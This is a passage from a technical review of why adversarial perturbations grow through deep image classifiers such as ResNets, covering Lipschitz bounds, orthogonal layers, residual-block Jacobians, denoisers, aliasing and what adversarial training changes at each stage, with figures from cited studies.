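ResNet-50 has 16 blocks. If every branch had a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5, the bound would be 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, ignoring the learned maps on some skip connections and everything outside the blocks. The network would reach this bound only if every branch output a perturbation half as long as the one on the skip connection and pointing in exactly the same direction. If the two were always at right angles, each block would lengthen the perturbation by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²), about 1.12, and all 16 blocks together by a factor of about 6. If they always pointed in opposite directions, each block would halve the perturbation. The bound leaves out this angle,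 which varies with the image and the attack and mostly determines how much the perturbation grows or shrinks.

Batch normalisation loosens the bound further. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the largest of these numbers as the layer's constant. For example, a convolution might stretch one of two channels tenfold and leave the other unchanged, while the normalisation after it does the opposite. Each layer then has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but no perturbation grows more than tenfold. Merging the normalisation into the convolution's weights before computing the norm removes this particular error.

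### How far the bound is from the measured sensitivity

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet three times and compared the product bound with the largest Jacobian norm they found among 200,000 training images. The bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher, and it was already around 10²⁷ before training.

Overestimating the growth by a factor of about 6 at each of 50 layers is enough to produce a gap of that size. The weights don't show how the overestimate is distributed across the layers, so one can't correct each layer's estimate and recover a ranking.

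The largest Jacobian norm in a sample is a lower bound on the true constant, which could lie anywhere between that and the product bound. Khromov and Singh therefore looked for inputs with larger norms. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms in a ResNet-18 and averaged them in pairs, which shifted the distribution of norms up by less than a factor of 2. On CIFAR-10, computing the Jacobian at adversarially perturbed images raised the lower bound only marginally. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, where they could sample the whole input region densely. For that network, the lower bound was 136, the densely sampled estimate 144 and the product bound 389. These searches don't rule out an image with a far larger norm, but they make it likely that the true constant is much closer to the sampled value than to the product bound.

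The product also doesn't reliably rise and fall with the real sensitivity. Over the last 30 of ResNet-50's 90 training epochs, the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted imply that the product grew about nineteenfold, while the largest measured Jacobian norm grew by about a fifth. In small fully connected networks with random, untrained weights, the product rose with depth while the measured sensitivity fell.

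### Layer norms in adversarially trained networks

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarially trained networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of naturally trained ones. If large norms were what made networks vulnerable, adversarial training should have reduced them. The experiments compared natural training with three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using VGG-11, which has no skip connections, and three residual networks (ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF). The increase in norms was especially clear in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

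These are L∞ norms, which limit how much the largest change to any activation can grow. For a convolution, the L∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output channel. It suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, but L∞ norms and spectral norms can rank layers differently. The comparison therefore shows that robust networks don't need small L∞ norms, but not whether their spectral norms also rose.

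Conversely, the paper tests whether reducing the norms during natural training improves robustness. One method, singular value clipping, lowers any singular value of a convolution above a threshold to that threshold. At limits of 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy was practically zero with or without such methods, so the comparison uses a limit of 1/255. The values below are robust accuracies in percent, measured with AutoAttack.

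| Network | No clipping | Threshold 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

Moderate clipping improved ResNet-18's robustness by up to six points, but the tightest threshold made all four networks less robust than they were without clipping. The paper suggests that a network with constrained weights may have to give up some smoothness around the images to stay accurate.

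Another possible reason is that when the paper's methods reduced the norms of the convolutions, the norms of the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew very large, apparently compensating for the reduction. In those cases, the constraint moved the amplification to a neighbouring layer instead of removing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against constraining the convolutions alone, but weaker evidence about networks in which every operation is constrained.

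An example in the same paper shows that layers with large norms can together amplify nothing. One layer multiplies two activations by 1,000 and 0, and the next multiplies them by 0 and 1,000. Each layer has a norm of 1,000, so the product bound is a million, but the output is zero for every input.

### Networks whose layers cannot amplify

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. The product bound then becomes useful, because it no longer grows with depth. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, trained networks with this aim. After each ordinary update of a weight matrix W, they make a small correction:

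W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which moves it toward 1. With β = 0.0003, the value used for CIFAR-10, one correction moves a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982, but training repeats the correction at every step. In the fully connected networks trained this way, the singular values ended up tightly concentrated around 1.

Convolutions need an additional step because neighbouring patches overlap. A 3 × 3 convolution can use the same activation in nine patches, which can triple the length of a perturbation. Dividing the output by 3 guarantees a constant of at most 1, but it can weaken the signal unnecessarily. For example, a filter that copies its input can't amplify anything, but after the division it passes on only a third of the signal.

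Residual blocks need a change too. A sum of two paths with constants of 1 has a bound of 2, and the 12 blocks of WRN-28-10 would give 2¹², or 4,096. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average,

αx + (1 − α)R(x), with α between 0 and 1,

and let training choose α. If R has a constant of at most 1, the block does as well.

An ordinary WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 76.6% of images correctly under FGSM, a single-step attack, when the perturbation was about 1% as long as the image. The Parseval version classified 81.8% correctly. At about 2.2%, the accuracies were 67.2% and 69.1%. These gains are modest, and an attack with many steps would probably have lowered all the accuracies. With near-orthogonal weights but no averaging, accuracy under the larger attack was only 61.4%, lower than the ordinary network's. The averaging seems to matter there, although among the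 adversarially trained networks, the version without it did slightly better at the same attack size.

Later methods make the convolution itself orthogonal, which means that it preserves the length of every perturbation exactly. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, let training adjust an unconstrained convolution V and use

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V

in the network. This keeps the directions that V distinguishes and sets all its singular values to 1. They compute it separately for each spatial frequency, on the same kind of small matrices that Szegedy and colleagues used to find the norm. To lower the resolution without discarding anything, they rearrange each 2 × 2 patch into four channels.

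For each image, the margin and the constant of a network like this give a certified distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified distance is at least a given size. With 40-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues raised it from the previous best of 59.04% to 63.50% at an L2 distance of 36/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 32.57% to 34.59%. Unlike accuracy under AutoAttack, these figures can't fall when someone invents a better attack.

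However, 36/255 is a short distance, about 0.14, or roughly a twelfth of the length of the largest perturbation within the usual 8/255 limit. At 108/255, three times as far, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.39%, even with additional unlabelled images in training.

### How an attack succeeds without amplification

A constant of 1 limits how far the perturbation can move the logits, but it also limits how far apart the network can move two classes. Network A, the two-number example from the beginning, computes s = x₁ + 20x₂ and fails when the attacker sets x₂ to −0.1. Dividing the score by √401, or about 20, prevents the network from lengthening any perturbation, but it also reduces the score of a clean plus input from 1 to 0.05. The attack now changes the score by 0.1 instead of 2, which is still enough to flip the answer.

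The same rescaling would reduce any finite Lipschitz constant to 1 without changing any prediction. Limiting the constant during training therefore helps only if the network also learns features that keep the margins large. Since the network can't then amplify small differences, those features must already differ enough between classes in the input images.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* reports that the best CIFAR-10 model of a 2019 orthogonal method, Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization, had 72.2% clean accuracy but only 8.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks had reached 59.5% by then. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a logit margin of about 2.5 is enough to withstand every perturbation within that limit, so most of the correctly classified images must have had smaller margins. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the orthogonal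 network, because its constraint concerns L2 length, while the attack limits the change to each pixel value.

Xu and colleagues add skip connections to such networks because deep stacks of their layers are hard to train, and they set each block's output to the average x/2 + R(x)/2. The skip connection carries only half of each perturbation, so the branch determines how much of the perturbation remains in the output. If an orthogonal branch returns the perturbation unchanged, the two halves add up to the original. If it rotates the perturbation by 90 degrees, the sum is about 29% shorter than the original, and if it reverses the sign, the halves cancel.

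This allows a residual block to do something that an orthogonal convolution can't do by itself. Take a branch that keeps x₁ and changes x₂ to −x₂. It preserves all lengths, so on its own it would pass the attack on network A to the next layer at full strength. Averaged with the skip connection, it gives

½(x₁, x₂) + ½(x₁, −x₂) = (x₁, 0),

which removes the harmful direction and leaves the useful one intact. A branch that reversed x₁ instead would erase the class and keep the attack, and its spectral norm would be exactly the same.

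## How does a perturbation grow in a naturally trained network?

Computing Jacobians at real images shows whether a residual block cancels a harmful direction, passes it on unchanged or stretches it, which can't be determined from the norms of the block's weights. Rothauge and colleagues computed these Jacobians for two naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-56, which has 9 residual blocks in each of its three stages, and ResNet-110, which has 18.

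### The singular values of trained blocks

In an ordinary block of these networks, most singular values are close to 1, largely because of the skip connection, so the block barely changes the length of a perturbation in most directions. If the branch responds to only r of a block's n input directions, its Jacobian J_R has rank r, and at least n − 2r singular values of I + J_R equal exactly 1. In stage 3, with 4,096 activations, a branch that responds to 500 directions leaves at least 3,096 singular values at 1. The ReLU after the addition then sets some of them to zero.

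Rothauge and colleagues tested this dependence on the architecture. When they multiplied the skip connection by a number α, the cluster of singular values moved from 1 to α. The cluster disappeared when they replaced a block's weights with random noise of the same norm, so it also depends on training.

Every block they show also has some singular values above 1, and perturbations grow along the corresponding directions. The number of these values falls slightly from the beginning of ResNet-110 to its end. The share of singular values at 1 rises in the first two stages, then drops sharply in stage 3, where many more are zero. The last stage therefore erases directions that earlier stages would have passed on.

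The downsampling blocks at the start of stages 2 and 3 differ in that no large share of their singular values lies near 1. Some difference is unavoidable because these blocks halve the number of activations, so at least half of the input directions must map to zero. The first block of stage 1, which keeps the number of activations the same, still has many singular values near 1.

The Jacobian's singular values were almost the same for five different test images. This is a little surprising, because the Jacobian depends on which ReLUs the image activates. However, matrices with equal singular values can stretch entirely different directions, so this doesn't mean that every image is vulnerable to the same perturbation.

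The singular values of a whole stage's Jacobian do not cluster at 1, and a few are very large. Blocks that each leave most directions nearly unchanged can therefore together strongly amplify a few directions.

### Growth through the three stages

To see whether perturbations align with those directions, Rothauge and colleagues tracked FGSM attacks and equally large random noise through ResNet-110, block by block, for ten test images. In the first two stages, both mostly grew, and the attacks grew faster. In stage 3, the random noise shrank, while the attacks grew sharply near the end.

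The shrinking is consistent with the singular value spectra. For random noise spread evenly over all directions, a block's average squared gain equals the mean of its squared singular values, and the many zero singular values in stage 3 lower that mean. An adversarial perturbation can still grow in the same block because its gain depends only on the directions it occupies.

Ten images and a single-step attack (FGSM) are weak evidence for a general law. Including only successful attacks probably also exaggerates the late jump, because the noise used for comparison didn't have to change the answer. Rothauge and colleagues leave open how much of the jump is due to FGSM.

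### Why the jump comes late

The jump occurs even though the late blocks have fewer directions in which a perturbation can grow. Rothauge and colleagues explain it by the perturbation's alignment with the direction that a block stretches most. They computed the components of the perturbations entering blocks 12, 14, 16 and 18 of stage 3 along the singular vectors of each block's Jacobian. At block 18, the last one, the component along the most strongly stretched direction was much larger than at earlier blocks. Random perturbations showed no such alignment. The Jacobians also predicted the change in perturbation size well, so the linear approximation seems adequate for a single block.

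Two dimensions are enough to show how alignment delays growth. Leave out the final ReLU, so that a block turns a perturbation δ into

δ′ = (I + J)δ,

and let J multiply the first component by 1.5 and the second by −0.5. The whole block then multiplies them by 2.5 and 0.5. Send the perturbation (0.2, 1) through three identical blocks of this kind.

| Point | Perturbation | Length | Gain of the block |
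|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, 1) | 1.02 | |
| After block 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| After block 2 | (1.25, 0.25) | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| After block 3 | (3.125, 0.125) | 3.13 | 2.45 |

Block 1 seems to dampen the perturbation and block 3 to amplify it, although the two blocks are identical. This is because the first two blocks turn the perturbation toward the direction that each block stretches, and its total length grows only once the component in that direction dominates. A perturbation that starts at (0, 1) has no component in that direction, so the three blocks shrink it to an eighth of its length.

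A perturbation can therefore jump in size late in the network because of a component that was already present in earlier layers. Removing the first component anywhere before block 3 would prevent the jump, and the earlier it is removed, the smaller it is.

The example assumes that all three blocks stretch the same direction. If block 2 instead multiplied the first component by 0.5 and the second by 2.5, blocks 1 and 2 together would multiply each component by only 1.25, rather than multiplying the first by 6.25. A stage's amplification depends as much on whether its blocks stretch the same direction as on their singular values.

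### Do the blocks stretch the same directions?

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found that they often do. Most of their networks have 16 blocks, with at most one change of resolution, so that they could compare the Jacobians of many blocks directly. They computed

U_jᵀ J_i V_j,

where J_i is the Jacobian of the branch in block i, and U_j and V_j contain the 30 most important output and input directions of the branch in block j. If the two branches stretch the same directions, the large entries of the result lie on its diagonal. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a clear diagonal appeared for almost every pair of blocks. It was absent before training, and also in trained networks without skip connections.

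Blocks that agree can compound each other's effect, and the size of the branches' singular values decides how quickly. For a fully connected residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Li and Papyan found that the largest singular value of branch i was close to 1/i from about the sixth block on. A perturbation along the shared direction then grows by

(1 + 1/6) × (1 + 1/7) × … × (1 + 1/16) = 17/6,

or about 2.8 times over 11 blocks. This is growth in proportion to depth, far slower than exponential growth.

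The 1/i pattern has a geometric interpretation. Li and Papyan found that an image's activations move along a nearly straight line in equal steps. After i steps the activation vector is i steps long, so the next step lengthens it by a fraction 1/i. A perturbation along the same line grows at the same rate as the clean activations, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio stays the same.

All of this holds for Jacobians computed on training images. In a footnote, Li and Papyan report that the growth becomes exponential at the decision boundary, where the logits are close to zero. This is consistent with a theorem about a simplified two-class model in which training can choose the Jacobians freely. At the boundary, that model has an optimal solution in which all blocks have the same largest singular value. If that value were 0.3, 11 blocks would stretch a perturbation by a factor of 18 instead of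 2.8.

A successful attack has to cross the boundary, so the Jacobian at the clean image may badly underestimate growth at the far end of the path. This could also reconcile the two papers, which seem to conflict because one finds that branches weaken with depth and the other finds a jump in the last block. But the footnote gives no numbers, and Li and Papyan did not attack any images. They also used unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they say strengthens the alignment. Their fully connected network reached only 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their convolutional networks reached 87% to 89%.

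Li and Papyan conjecture that misclassified images join the wrong class's line in the first few layers, which would make those layers the most important for accuracy on new images. They haven't tested this either.

### The noise that a denoiser leaves behind

If a network amplifies a few directions strongly, removing most of a perturbation from the image may not help. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* documents this for Inception v3. The attacks below could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The pixel error is the average distance between the clean image and the image the classifier receives.

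| Denoiser | Training goal | Pixel error under attack | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | restore pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-Net | restore pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| U-Net | restore last convolutional features | | 67.4% | 76.1% |
| U-Net | restore logits | | 69.2% | 76.2% |
| U-Net | predict the correct class | | 73.2% | 74.9% |

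An autoencoder passes the image through a narrow middle layer, which loses fine detail. A U-Net adds connections that carry the detail around that layer. The pixel-trained U-Net removed more than 60% of the error but did not improve accuracy on attacked images. The autoencoder more than doubled that accuracy, even though it removed less than 20% of the error. Its narrow layer probably destroyed some of the detail the attack relied on, but it also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

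The pixel-trained U-Net failed because the noise it left behind grew again from layer to layer. The paper's remedy was to judge the denoiser by the result of this growth. Its guided denoiser minimises

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one, and f_l the frozen classifier up to layer l. That layer is either the last convolution or the logits. A remaining error in a direction that the classifier ignores now costs nothing, while a small error in an amplified direction costs a lot.

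On average, the logit-trained denoiser overcorrected the attack's changes to the pixels, and its corrections varied widely. The paper concludes that the denoiser partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a new one that pushes the classifier back toward the right answer.

A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also raised a residual network's accuracy on the same kind of attacks from 38.4% to 71.7%. Training the denoiser with the residual network itself raised it to 72.9%. The two architectures therefore seem to amplify many of the same directions. Skip connections can't be the main cause of this amplification, because Inception v3 has none.

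These accuracies don't show that the denoiser is a secure defence. The attacks targeted only the classifiers, so an attacker who includes the denoiser in the gradient computation might find perturbations that survive it. The experiment's measurement of amplification doesn't depend on whether the defence is secure.

### Ordinary image corruptions

Natural corruptions such as fog and blur aren't optimised to mislead a network, so they help test whether only attacks grow with depth. In the ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues studied, stable features declined with depth under all 15 corruptions they tried, although their measure ignores the size of the clean activations. This trend differs from the ResNet-110 measurements, in which random noise shrank in the last stage. However, fog changes an image far more, and less randomly, than faint noise does.

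They also applied their method at different depths. Early in training, it keeps the half of a layer's filters whose outputs change least under corruption, replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped copies, and freezes the result. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with the method applied at only one position.

| Position | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
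| Nowhere | 69.2 | 32.9 |
| Stem | 68.6 | 34.8 |
| Layer 3 | 69.1 | 33.2 |
| Layer 5 | 68.6 | 33.0 |
| Layer 7 | 67.7 | 32.1 |
| Layer 9 | 66.5 | 30.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that stabilising features early works best because unstable features otherwise spread through later layers. The table is compatible with that, but a simpler explanation fits the lower rows equally well. Freezing shuffled filters deep in the network seems to damage it in general, since clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points at layer 9 and corrupted accuracy by 2.3. The stem's advantage over layer 3 is also smaller than the spread between random seeds, across which the stem result ranged from 34.2 to 37.6.

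### Skip connections before training

Theory can explain more about what the architecture contributes, but most of it concerns networks with random weights. Mean-field theory assumes very wide layers, so that the random weights average out and simple formulas describe how lengths and angles change from layer to layer. Many of its results are about gradients, which travel backward through the transposes of the layers' Jacobians. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so if gradients explode going backward, perturbations can explode going forward.

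Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, compared fully connected networks with and without skip connections. In tanh networks without them, the angle between two images' activations approaches a fixed value exponentially fast, and gradients typically vanish or explode exponentially. After a few layers, the activations no longer reflect how similar the two images were. With skip connections, the angle changes only polynomially, so similar images keep similar activations through many more layers.

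In most of the residual designs studied, the size of the gradient grows more slowly than exponentially with depth. The exception is the full residual block with ReLU, the design closest to the blocks people use, where the gradient at the input still grows exponentially.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, derived a matching result for attacks. In a random network with L layers, an attack of size ε changes the output by at most

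ε · β · ω^(L/2),

where β depends on the norms and on the input and output dimensions. For ReLU networks, ω = σ²/2 without skip connections and 1 + σ²/2 with them, where σ² sets the variance of the random weights. At the common choice σ² = 2, the plain network has ω = 1 and the bound doesn't grow. The residual network has ω = 2, and 18 layers multiply the bound by 2⁹ = 512.

In this model, skip connections increase the perturbation's absolute size, because each full-strength branch adds to a skip path that doesn't shrink the perturbation. But the clean activations also grow by a factor of √2 per layer, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio stays roughly constant. A plain network matches this only if σ² is exactly right. At σ² = 1.6, its signal and gradients shrink to 0.89 times their size at each layer, which makes a deep network hard to train.

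Weaker branches also limit the absolute growth. If each of D branches is scaled by 1/√D, ω falls from 2 to 1 + 1/D, and the total growth is (1 + 1/D)^(D/2), which never exceeds √e (about 1.65) at any depth.

### Skip connections after training

Training can change how a perturbation grows. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* tested the effect of branch scaling by adding random noise to the weights and activations of every layer. It defines a network's tolerance as the noise level, relative to the typical size of those values, at which accuracy falls halfway to chance.

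In fully connected residual networks with a fixed branch factor of 1/√8, the tolerance fell from 0.38 at 8 layers to 0.20 at 64. With a factor of 1/√D, where D is the number of layers, it rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41. The two designs are identical at 8 layers and both have skip connections, so the scaling must account for the difference.

Trained convolutional networks barely needed the scaling, because training had moved them toward mild damping. On CIFAR-10, amplification in most of them stayed flat or fell slightly as depth increased, even without skip connections. In residual networks with full-strength branches, doubling the depth raised amplification by only about 6%, whereas in the random model it grows exponentially with depth.

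This result is encouraging for random errors, but it doesn't extend to attacks. The noise had no preferred direction, and in ResNet-110 random perturbations shrank in the same stage where adversarial ones grew sharply. The experiments also did not perturb the input image.

### Batch normalisation

Most of the networks in that study had no normalisation, which real residual networks almost always use. One exception applied layer normalisation to the input of each branch, and its amplification stayed flat at full branch strength. With normalised input, each branch returns an output of roughly constant size, while the activations on the skip path accumulate and grow. Later branches therefore change the total by a smaller and smaller fraction, which has much the same effect as scaling them down.

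The original residual networks used batch normalisation. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Greg Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in random fully connected networks without skip connections, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, whatever the weight variance or activation function. Theory at initialisation is again a poor guide to training, because the range of the gradients shrank dramatically after a single training step.

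*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports that batch normalization lowered trained networks' robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets.

One way a perturbation could grow is through channels that hardly vary. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by γ/ν, where ν reflects how much the channel varied across the training images and γ is a learned weight. Suppose the clean values of two channels have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, and an attack shifts both by 0.05. With γ = 1, normalisation leaves the first channel unchanged and multiplies the second by 20. The attack's length rises from 0.07 to 1, while the typical variation of the clean signal rises only from 1 to 1.4. The ratio of perturbation to signal stays the same within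 each channel, but across both channels together it rises from 7% to about 70%. Learning a small γ for the second channel would prevent this, but training on clean images may put little pressure on the network to do so.

Galloway and colleagues compared whole networks, so their result doesn't single out a stage. Batch normalisation follows nearly every convolution, including the stem.

### Aliasing where the resolution drops

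Downsampling is a more specific possible cause because it happens at only a few places. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second value in each row. If a row of activations reads 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, the same as it would keep from a row of ones. This effect, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one, is called aliasing. An attacker could exploit it with a faint alternating pattern that becomes a uniform shift at lower resolution.

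Averaging neighbouring values before downsampling would remove the alternating pattern. The convolutions before a strided layer can learn to do this, but nothing requires them to. In the downsampling blocks of residual networks, the skip connection usually uses only one position in four and has no filter of its own.

Aliasing is associated with lower robustness. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that adversarially robust networks alias less in their downsampling layers than other networks. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) observed that aliasing increases when adversarial training with FGSM, a single-step attack, suffers catastrophic overfitting, in which the network overfits to that attack. Either observation could mean that aliasing makes networks fragile, or that robust networks happen to rely on smoother features.

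Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to a causal test by reducing aliasing using only untrained, structural changes to the layers. The resulting classifiers were more robust, which suggests that aliasing contributes to the fragility of naturally trained networks. Combined with robust training, the same changes improved results against attacks with an L2 limit. Against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, as most benchmarks do, they brought no gain and sometimes a minimal loss.

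Later stage boundaries may be more vulnerable to perturbations. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) found that activations in deeper layers contain more fine patterns, and its method learned stronger blurring there in a ResNet-101.

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that the boundaries are the main weak points. It confirmed that an image classifier doesn't prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, but also found that redundant channels help networks tell fine patterns apart. A stride of 2 can reduce a row that alternates between 1 and −1 to 1, 1, 1, the same output as a row of ones. If a second channel shifts both rows by one position before the stride, the alternating row gives −1, −1, −1 and the row of ones still gives 1, 1, 1, so the two channels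 together preserve the difference.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), which is about shifted images, traces aliasing to the activation functions as well. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave and leaves sharp corners, which contain finer patterns than the grid can represent. Since every residual block contains ReLUs, aliasing can arise anywhere in a stage. In any case, the sharpest growth that Rothauge and colleagues saw in ResNet-110 came at the end of stage 3, well over a dozen blocks after the last strided layer.

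## What does adversarial training change at each stage?

In the naturally trained ResNet-110, the effect of attacks grew through all three stages, most sharply at the end of the last one. Adversarial training has to interrupt this growth somewhere. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* found that layer norms in adversarially trained networks were comparable to or larger than those in naturally trained ones, so the training doesn't work by making the weights small. When perturbations start at the image, measurements suggest that adversarially and naturally trained networks differ from the early layers on. This seems to be contradicted by measurements of perturbations that start at a hidden layer, which find that the later layers of adversarially trained networks are still fragile.

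### From the image to each layer

Croce and colleagues compared a naturally trained WRN-28-10 with the robustly trained WRN-28-10s in their public collection. Their leaderboard lists ten of these, with robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 54.92% and 62.76%. They ran a separate search for each layer to estimate the local Lipschitz constant of the network from its input up to that layer.

The naturally trained network had the largest constant at every measured layer, including the logits. Networks can reasonably be compared at the same layer because they all have the same number of activations there. Comparing layers within one network is harder because the L1 norm in this measure adds up the changes to all activations, and WRN-28-10 has 163,840 activations at the end of stage 1 but 40,960 at the end of stage 3.

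The constants are also cumulative, so each one includes the effect of all earlier layers. Suppose the natural network is ten times as sensitive as a robust one at the stem and still ten times as sensitive at the logits. The layers after the stem then change sensitivity by the same factor in both networks, and the stem alone could account for the difference. So the lower constants at later layers don't show that adversarial training made those layers less sensitive.

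The two networks with Swish activations had seemed less smooth in the middle layers than the other robust networks, but they had the lowest constants of all at the output. Swish multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the value, so it passes on part of the small changes to negative activations that a ReLU would remove. Those changes could raise a sum over many thousands of activations without doing much harm. Both networks are among the most robust, so a high constant in the middle layers doesn't rule out robustness.

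Across a larger set of architectures, Croce and colleagues found that networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant at the output clearly tended to have higher robust accuracy. Some of this may reflect the size of the logits, since scaling them all down lowers the constant without changing any prediction. They also found that robust networks are underconfident, meaning their predicted probabilities are lower than their accuracy justifies, and smaller logits would have that effect.

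### Where the gap opens

The perturbation-to-signal ratio avoids this problem of scale. Bakiskan and colleagues tracked this ratio through two networks on CIFAR-10, one trained naturally and one adversarially. The gap between the two networks widened rapidly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones.

The ratio is in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so the amount the gap widens at a layer depends only on how many times more the ratio grows there in the natural network than in the robust one. If the ratio triples in the natural network and stays the same in the robust one, the gap widens by about 9.5 dB. A gap that widens fastest early on means that adversarial training makes the largest proportional difference there. It also means that the later layers contribute, since otherwise the gap would stay constant after the early stages.

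To explain the pattern, Bakiskan and colleagues say that a perturbation can grow sharply as it passes through the network unless the early layers attenuate it. Under attack, the average loss was 38.05 for their natural residual network and 1.63 for the robust one. For a single image, a loss of 38 means that a wrong logit exceeds the correct one by about 38.

However, a larger proportional rise doesn't always do more harm. A rise in the ratio from 1% to 10% is 20 dB, while a rise from 10% to 60% is only about 16 dB but is much more likely to change the prediction. The early layers could therefore account for most of the gap in decibels even if the damage to the prediction happens in the later layers.

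Another complication is that PGD follows the gradient of the network it attacks, so the two networks receive different input perturbations. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters by computing attacks on one wide residual network and applying them to another.

| Attack computed on | Applied to | Accuracy |
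|---|---|---|
| Natural WRN-28-10 | the same network | 0% |
| Natural WRN-28-5 | natural WRN-28-10 | 2% |
| Robust WRN-28-10 | natural WRN-28-10 | 79% |
| Natural WRN-28-10 | robust WRN-28-10 | 88% |
| Robust WRN-28-10 | the same network | 43% |

The natural network's attack had practically no effect on the robust network, whose clean accuracy is also about 88%. The robust network's attack did limited damage to the natural network, even though that network has no defence against its own attack. The two attacks evidently exploit different features of the image. The gap in the ratio therefore reflects differences both in how the early layers treat perturbations and in the perturbations they receive. Running both attacks through both networks would separate these effects.

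### From a hidden layer to the logits

Kumari and colleagues studied how sensitive the layers after a given hidden layer in an adversarially trained network are to changes in that layer's activations. For CIFAR-10, they used the wide residual network architecture of Mądry and colleagues.

Their attack on the activations lowered accuracy more than an attack on the image did, and the drop was generally larger when the attacked layer was deeper, except at the last few layers. They also estimated local Lipschitz constants. Adversarial training lowered the constant for the whole network, in agreement with Croce and colleagues, but adversarially and naturally trained networks showed no consistent difference for the parts that began at a hidden layer.

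| Study | Part of the network | Change applied | Result for adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | image to layer | worst pair of images found for each layer | lower constant at every layer |
| Bakiskan and colleagues | image to layer | PGD on the loss | lower ratio, with the gap widening fastest early |
| Kumari and colleagues | layer to logits | random noise at the layer | no consistent change in the constant |
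| Kumari and colleagues | layer to logits | PGD at the layer | lower accuracy than under an attack on the image |

These results are compatible if adversarial training mainly changes what reaches the later layers. For instance, Network A, the two-number example from the beginning, can be repaired by making layer 1 output 0 in place of x₂. This changes the score from x₁ + 20x₂ to x₁ and reduces the network's Lipschitz constant from about 20 to 1. But layer 2 still has its weight of 20, so the constant from layer 1's output to the score remains about 20.

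An attacker can also perturb the repaired network's activations directly after layer 1. An attack on the input changes these activations by at most 0.1, so a limit based on that change lets the attacker shift both of them by 0.1. For a plus input, layer 1 outputs (1, 0). The attacker changes this to (0.9, −0.1), and the score becomes 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which flips the answer. Layer 2 looks fragile because the test changes the second activation, which layer 1 keeps at 0 for every real input. Adversarial training does not push the weight of 20 toward 0, because the weight has no effect on the loss once layer 1 sets that activation to 0.

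The apparent disagreement also comes partly from how sensitivity is measured. The Lipschitz constant from a hidden layer to the logits depends on the scale of that layer's activations, which adversarial training may change, while the constant from the image to the logits doesn't. Estimates based on random noise, like those of Kumari and colleagues, can also be far too low. The lack of a pattern in these numbers is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training leaves the later layers unchanged.

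Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. The networks differ in age, size and training data, but Kumari and colleagues and Croce and colleagues both measured the sensitivity of the whole network, and their results agree. The most direct test would be to compare both halves of one network using a scale-free measure, which none of the three papers did.

### Training the later layers on perturbed activations

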